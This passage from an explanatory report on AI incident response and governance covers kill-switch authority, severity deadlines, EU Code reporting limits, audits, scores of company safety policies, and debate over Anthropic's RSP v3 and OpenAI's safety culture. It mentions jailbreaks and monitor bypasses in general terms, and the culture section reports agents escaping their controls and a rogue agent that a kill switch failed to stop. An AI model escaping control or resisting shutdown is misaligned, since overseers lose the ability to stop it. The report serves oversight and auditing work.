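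A ten-person firm can't separate the roles so neatly. The simplified version of the Code omits the rule that the executive in charge of monitoring can't also run product, so a founder could do both. In that case, a board member or paid adviser with no stake in the next launch should read the register every quarter and be available to staff who have concerns.

### Who can switch a feature off

Suppose a universal biology jailbreak appears on a forum at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. If only the head of product can restrict biology answers, the company has to wake them and ask them to do something that will hurt their own usage figures. Even a conscientious person in that position will tend to wait for more evidence.

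Under the Code, signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks are unacceptable or soon will be. The Code doesn't specify who makes that decision at night. The example company should let both the on-call safety engineer and the product team's on-call engineer take three actions without asking anyone: restrict biology answers so that only vetted users get them, cut off the code tool, or disconnect a data store. Lifting a restriction should take longer and require the chief risk officer's agreement, based on evidence the company specified in advance.

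The product team should still have a say and join a review within a day, because it knows which customers are affected and may be able to suggest a narrower restriction. With 20,000 biology questions a day, a four-hour false alarm disrupts about 3,300 of them, nearly all harmless. A few false alarms a year are worth accepting, but if there is one every week, people will start looking for ways round the rule.

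Companies' published policies give more detail on who approves a release than on who can order an urgent stop. Stelling and colleagues scored ten of twelve companies at 50% or higher on their release-decision procedures. Five companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, scored 10% or less on escalation procedures, which cover matters such as incident response.

### Deadlines by severity

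The following deadlines are an illustration and don't come from any law or standard.

| Severity | Example | Confirm | Contain | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A universal jailbreak for biological weapons | 4 hours | 4 hours, even if unconfirmed | 14 days |
| High | A way past the monitor that lets users attack outside systems | 1 day | 2 days | 30 days |
| Medium | A hidden instruction that exposes one conversation at a time | 5 days | 10 days | 60 days |
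| Low | A way to get low-risk answers that other tools also give | 20 days | Not needed | Next planned update |

The time limit starts when anyone in the company receives the report, even if a specialist doesn't open it until later. Until somebody has checked the report, the company should assume the claim is true when judging how severe the weakness is. It should act on critical findings before they are confirmed, because it can easily undo a mistaken restriction.

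The deadlines in the last column suit patches. A new biology filter takes the company three months, even if the policy says 14 days. If a weakness needs a new safeguard, the company should approve a dated plan within the 14 days and keep the restriction in place until the safeguard passes its tests. It should count every extension as a missed deadline, because otherwise the statistics will look good however slow the repairs are.

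The Code's time limits for serious incidents apply to reporting. Unless circumstances are exceptional, signatories must send an initial report to the AI Office, and where applicable to national authorities, within the following times.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself | 5 days |
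| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Signatories have twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, so the deadlines don't follow severity alone. The Code doesn't explain this, but one plausible reason is that a breach can spread to other organisations while the authorities wait for a report, and it may take longer to establish what part a model played in a death. Signatories must also report incidents when they only suspect that a model was involved, as long as the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right.

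These reporting limits start when the provider learns that its model was involved. If attackers used the assistant to break into a hospital's network on 1 March and the company found out on 20 March, a report on 25 March would be on time even though the break-in happened 24 days earlier. A company can therefore meet every reporting limit and still be slow to protect people, so it also needs its own deadlines. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may set further limits.

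The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and the provider's response. The root cause analysis can come later. The provider sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submits the final report within 60 days of the resolution.

According to a recital in the Code, the relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a provider hears of an incident. If the example company deletes session records after 14 days, its records from 1 March would be gone by the time it started looking. Keeping every conversation for a year would prevent this but make any data leak far more severe. A reasonable compromise is to keep the sessions that the monitor flagged and delete the rest, although the company would then lose its records of any attacks the monitor missed.

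### What a day of delay costs

Suppose a new jailbreak allows 200 successful misuses a day. The company takes 3 days to detect it, 2 to decide what to do and 9 to install a fix, so the total is

(3 + 2 + 9) × 200 = 2,800 misuses.

Halving the decision time saves one day, or 200 misuses. Halving the installation time saves 4.5 days, or 900.

Each day saved prevents 200 misuses, whichever stage it comes from, so the company should start with the delay that is easiest to shorten, which may not be installation. A rota of people authorised to decide might save a day with very little effort, while installing fixes twice as fast could require more engineers and a new test system.

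A stopgap helps more than either. If the on-call engineer imposes a restriction as soon as the company detects the jailbreak, and it blocks 90% of the misuse, the total falls from 2,800 misuses to 820, with 600 in the three days before detection and 220 in the 11 days after. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining misuse happens before detection, so the company should improve detection next. Halving the installation time would now prevent only 90 misuses.

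A constant rate is also unrealistic for a jailbreak that people share. If misuse starts at 50 a day and grows by 20% daily, 14 days produce about 2,960 misuses, close to the first total. But the last day accounts for 535 of them, so finishing one day sooner prevents more than twice as many misuses as it did at the constant rate. Applying the same restriction after three days would cut the total to about 460.

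### When the model belongs to somebody else

A bank that puts the company's assistant on its help pages depends on the company to fix problems quickly, and the company may depend on a model supplier. If the bank's report of a leak sits in a general support queue for four days, customers remain exposed for that time unless the bank can contain the problem itself.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter gives deployers only limited help. Signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with licensees and other firms that build on their models, which may involve agreements to share information about risks. They also tell these firms about any direct channel for reporting serious incidents. But the chapter does not require providers to warn deployers before changing a model or to show them detailed test results. The full Model Report goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

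A deployer therefore has to get these things by contract. The bank should ask for:

- thirty days' notice before a planned change of model, with both versions available in the meantime so that it can run its own tests. Emergency safety fixes should go in immediately, with notice the same day.
- results that give the model version, the tools in use, the number of attempts and the rate of false refusals.
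- a named contact who has to reply within a set time, and a promise to pass on relevant weaknesses that other customers report.
- permission to attack its own installation, so that the supplier's misuse detection doesn't ban the bank's testers.

A small deployer won't have the bargaining power to get all this, but it can choose a supplier that offers some of it as standard. It also controls much of the setup itself. The bank decides which data and tools the assistant can access, who can use it, how long to keep records, and whether a person has to approve a payment. It can also add its own filters. If the assistant can read only published help articles, a hidden instruction can't make it fetch account details, even if the model follows the instruction.

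The bank also needs a way to manage if it suddenly loses access to the supplier's model, as Claude Fable 5's customers did. Switching in a hurry to a model that nobody has tested on the bank's own system could create a worse problem than losing access. An ordinary search page may be a better fallback.

### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor will learn more by examining particular cases than by asking whether the company has a process, which will only produce a policy document. The auditor can pick five advances from the past year, without using the company's own list, and trace when each was published, when the company noticed it, who decided what to do and whether the decision took effect. If the company never noticed a widely discussed attack on web assistants, for example, its paperwork on the advances it did notice doesn't make up for that.

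The auditor should then ask for the following records:

- Change logs for the Framework and the register. The Code requires a log entry for every Framework update, with a version number, a date, and an account of what changed and why.
- Key decisions, which Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of, and the company's reasons for choosing or rejecting each method.
- The time from publication to decision for each relevant finding.
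- Register entries past their review date, sorted by severity.
- Occasions when the company didn't follow its own Framework, and the reasons for them.

The average time to a decision is easy to misreport by leaving out findings that are still open. Suppose the company decided on eight findings in five days each, and two others are still open after 90 days. The average for the closed findings is five days. Counting the open ones at their present age raises it to 22 days, and the final figure will be higher because those two are still undecided. The hardest findings tend to stay open longest, so leaving out open findings tends to exclude the ones the auditor most needs to see.

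A drill can show how the company would handle something new, which its records can't. Somebody outside the monitoring team takes a real jailbreak that the testers have kept private, writes it up as a forum post and adds it to the company's incoming items. Only the chief risk officer and the auditor know about the drill. They measure whether the filter passes the post on, how long the testers take to reproduce the jailbreak, and whether the on-call engineer acts. If nine of ten planted findings lead to a decision, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, so drills are better for exposing a broken process than for ranking good ones. The company should also actually operate its emergency switches, at a quiet hour, because a drill that stops at the decision doesn't show whether the switches work.

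The scope of an audit matters as much as the records. An audit can check whether staff followed the procedure, whether the safeguards work, or whether the company judged its risks correctly. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic committed to outside reviews about once a year but, as Stelling and colleagues note, limited them to whether it followed procedure. A company could pass such a review with full marks even if the filter it promptly tested, documented and approved doesn't work.

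Several things suggest that a process exists only on paper:

- The assistant has gained tools since release, but the register hasn't changed.
- The company raised a limit soon after crossing it and recorded no new evidence.
- The written reasons for a year's decisions all date from the week before the audit.
- The on-call engineer has never used the emergency switch, or needs the head of product's permission.
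- One person watches an indicator, sets its limit and signs off the review.
- No finding has ever delayed a launch.

Any one of these could have an innocent explanation. For instance, a young product may not yet have had a finding serious enough to delay a launch. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for three or four of them together.

Outside audits are still partly voluntary. The Code calls for external assurance "as appropriate". California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them, but Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Fining companies for breaking their own commitments also gives them a reason to promise less. In September 2026, six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would "self-police" AI development,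 according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor can't assume that a signatory has adopted any of these measures.

### What companies have promised in writing

Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies have committed to by scoring twelve published policies on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers roles, audits and culture. A policy scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it fully met. Vague wording such as "may" scored lower than a firm promise.

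| Company | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 75% |

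The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best promise any of the twelve had made on each criterion. Governance has the highest such score and the largest gap between that score and the median. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, has a management risk committee and promises yearly outside audits. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills, and OpenAI has a board committee that can reverse management's decisions. Other companies could adopt any of these measures without new research, whereas nobody yet has a very good method for analysing the risks. Even so, seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

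Companies don't always keep the promises that earned them these scores. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. G42's third place warrants some caution because SaferAI, which carried out the assessment, discloses that it helped write G42's framework. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten.

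The assessment also found policies becoming weaker without explanation. xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations, but by August the text read "may notify". Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Neither company explained why, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies had learned something or were avoiding a commitment. The example company's change log should give the reason for every edit.

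Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) present a more favourable picture in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*. They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant quotes from at least five companies. This is evidence against the claim that the Code demands things no company has considered. It doesn't show that five companies comply, and the researchers state that they didn't try to judge compliance. A sentence beginning "we may consider" could count as relevant in this study and still score poorly in the later assessment, so the two results are compatible.

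### Commercial pressure

Promises are hardest to keep when they would make a company pause while its rivals continue. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

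Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could result in "a world that is less safe" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

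The earlier biology figures show when the argument is correct. The example company's assistant added 0.019 attacks a year with safeguards and 0.124 without them. Suppose the company withdraws its assistant and a rival offers an equally capable one with no safeguards. The withdrawal reduces the total risk if fewer than about 15% of the would-be attackers switch to the rival (0.019 ÷ 0.124), and increases it if more do. However, this calculation assumes that a pause doesn't affect what rivals or governments do, and people who favour pauses usually hope that it will. Every company can also make the same argument about every other company.

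Critics focused on trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post defending the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The May 2025 version supports this defence, since according to Stelling and colleagues it already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had reached the same capabilities without equivalent ones.

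In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one supporter says such policies were meant to turn into regulation. He now considers that extremely unlikely, so the new version relies on openness instead. A critic replies that outsiders never knew when Anthropic would pause, because that depended on whether its leadership thought pausing was a good idea. If the critic is right, Anthropic gave up less in 2026 than the headlines suggested, but people who had relied on its pledge to pause had less reason to than they believed.

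The supporter's view of regulation seems too pessimistic in one respect. GovAI points out that frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Signatories of the EU's Code commit to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, with no exception for what competitors do. But each signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable", so competitive pressure can still influence them. The example company can at least make that influence visible by requiring anyone who loosens a limit because of a competitor to record that reason in the change log.

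### Culture

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026. In an essay in the Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that the company's culture was broken and that "the time for trial and error is over" (The Business Times, *‘Time for trial and error is over’*). He criticised "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge.

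Robinson had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 major launches, so he was well placed to compare the documents with what people did. In passages that thezvi quotes, he says rules and laws aren't enough without a change in culture. As far as he knew, none of the colleagues he met in three and a half years had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy and slow planning that one human error can't cause a disaster. Tom's Hardware reports that his examples included the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

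OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It did pause training twice in 2026, as described earlier, but both pauses came after agents had escaped their controls, which fits Robinson's description of the company as reactive.

Robinson's account comes from one person who had just left, so the response from Joshua Achiam of OpenAI carries some weight. Achiam called the core of the critique correct and said that practices that worked for 2025's models no longer prevent serious incidents. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment as a massive success and said that if the industry had now learned that further scaling was too dangerous, it had learned this through iterative deployment.

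Miles Brundage argues that companies should learn from experience what they can't learn without it, but that releasing a product with known flaws only gets it out sooner. No tester could have listed every jailbreak that the example company's users would invent, so some later repairs are unavoidable. For each weakness found after release, an auditor can ask whether anyone in the company knew about it before launch. If the answer is often yes, more monitoring won't help much, because the company already knew about the flaws and released the product anyway.

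The Code lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including leaders who explain the Framework to staff, incentives that don't reward excessive risk-taking, and no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. Most of these are hard to verify from documents, so the auditor could ask about the last few times somebody objected to a launch on safety grounds, then find out what happened to the launch and to the person. If nobody uses an internal reporting channel, there may be nothing wrong, or staff may be afraid to use it. An anonymous survey is one way to find out which.
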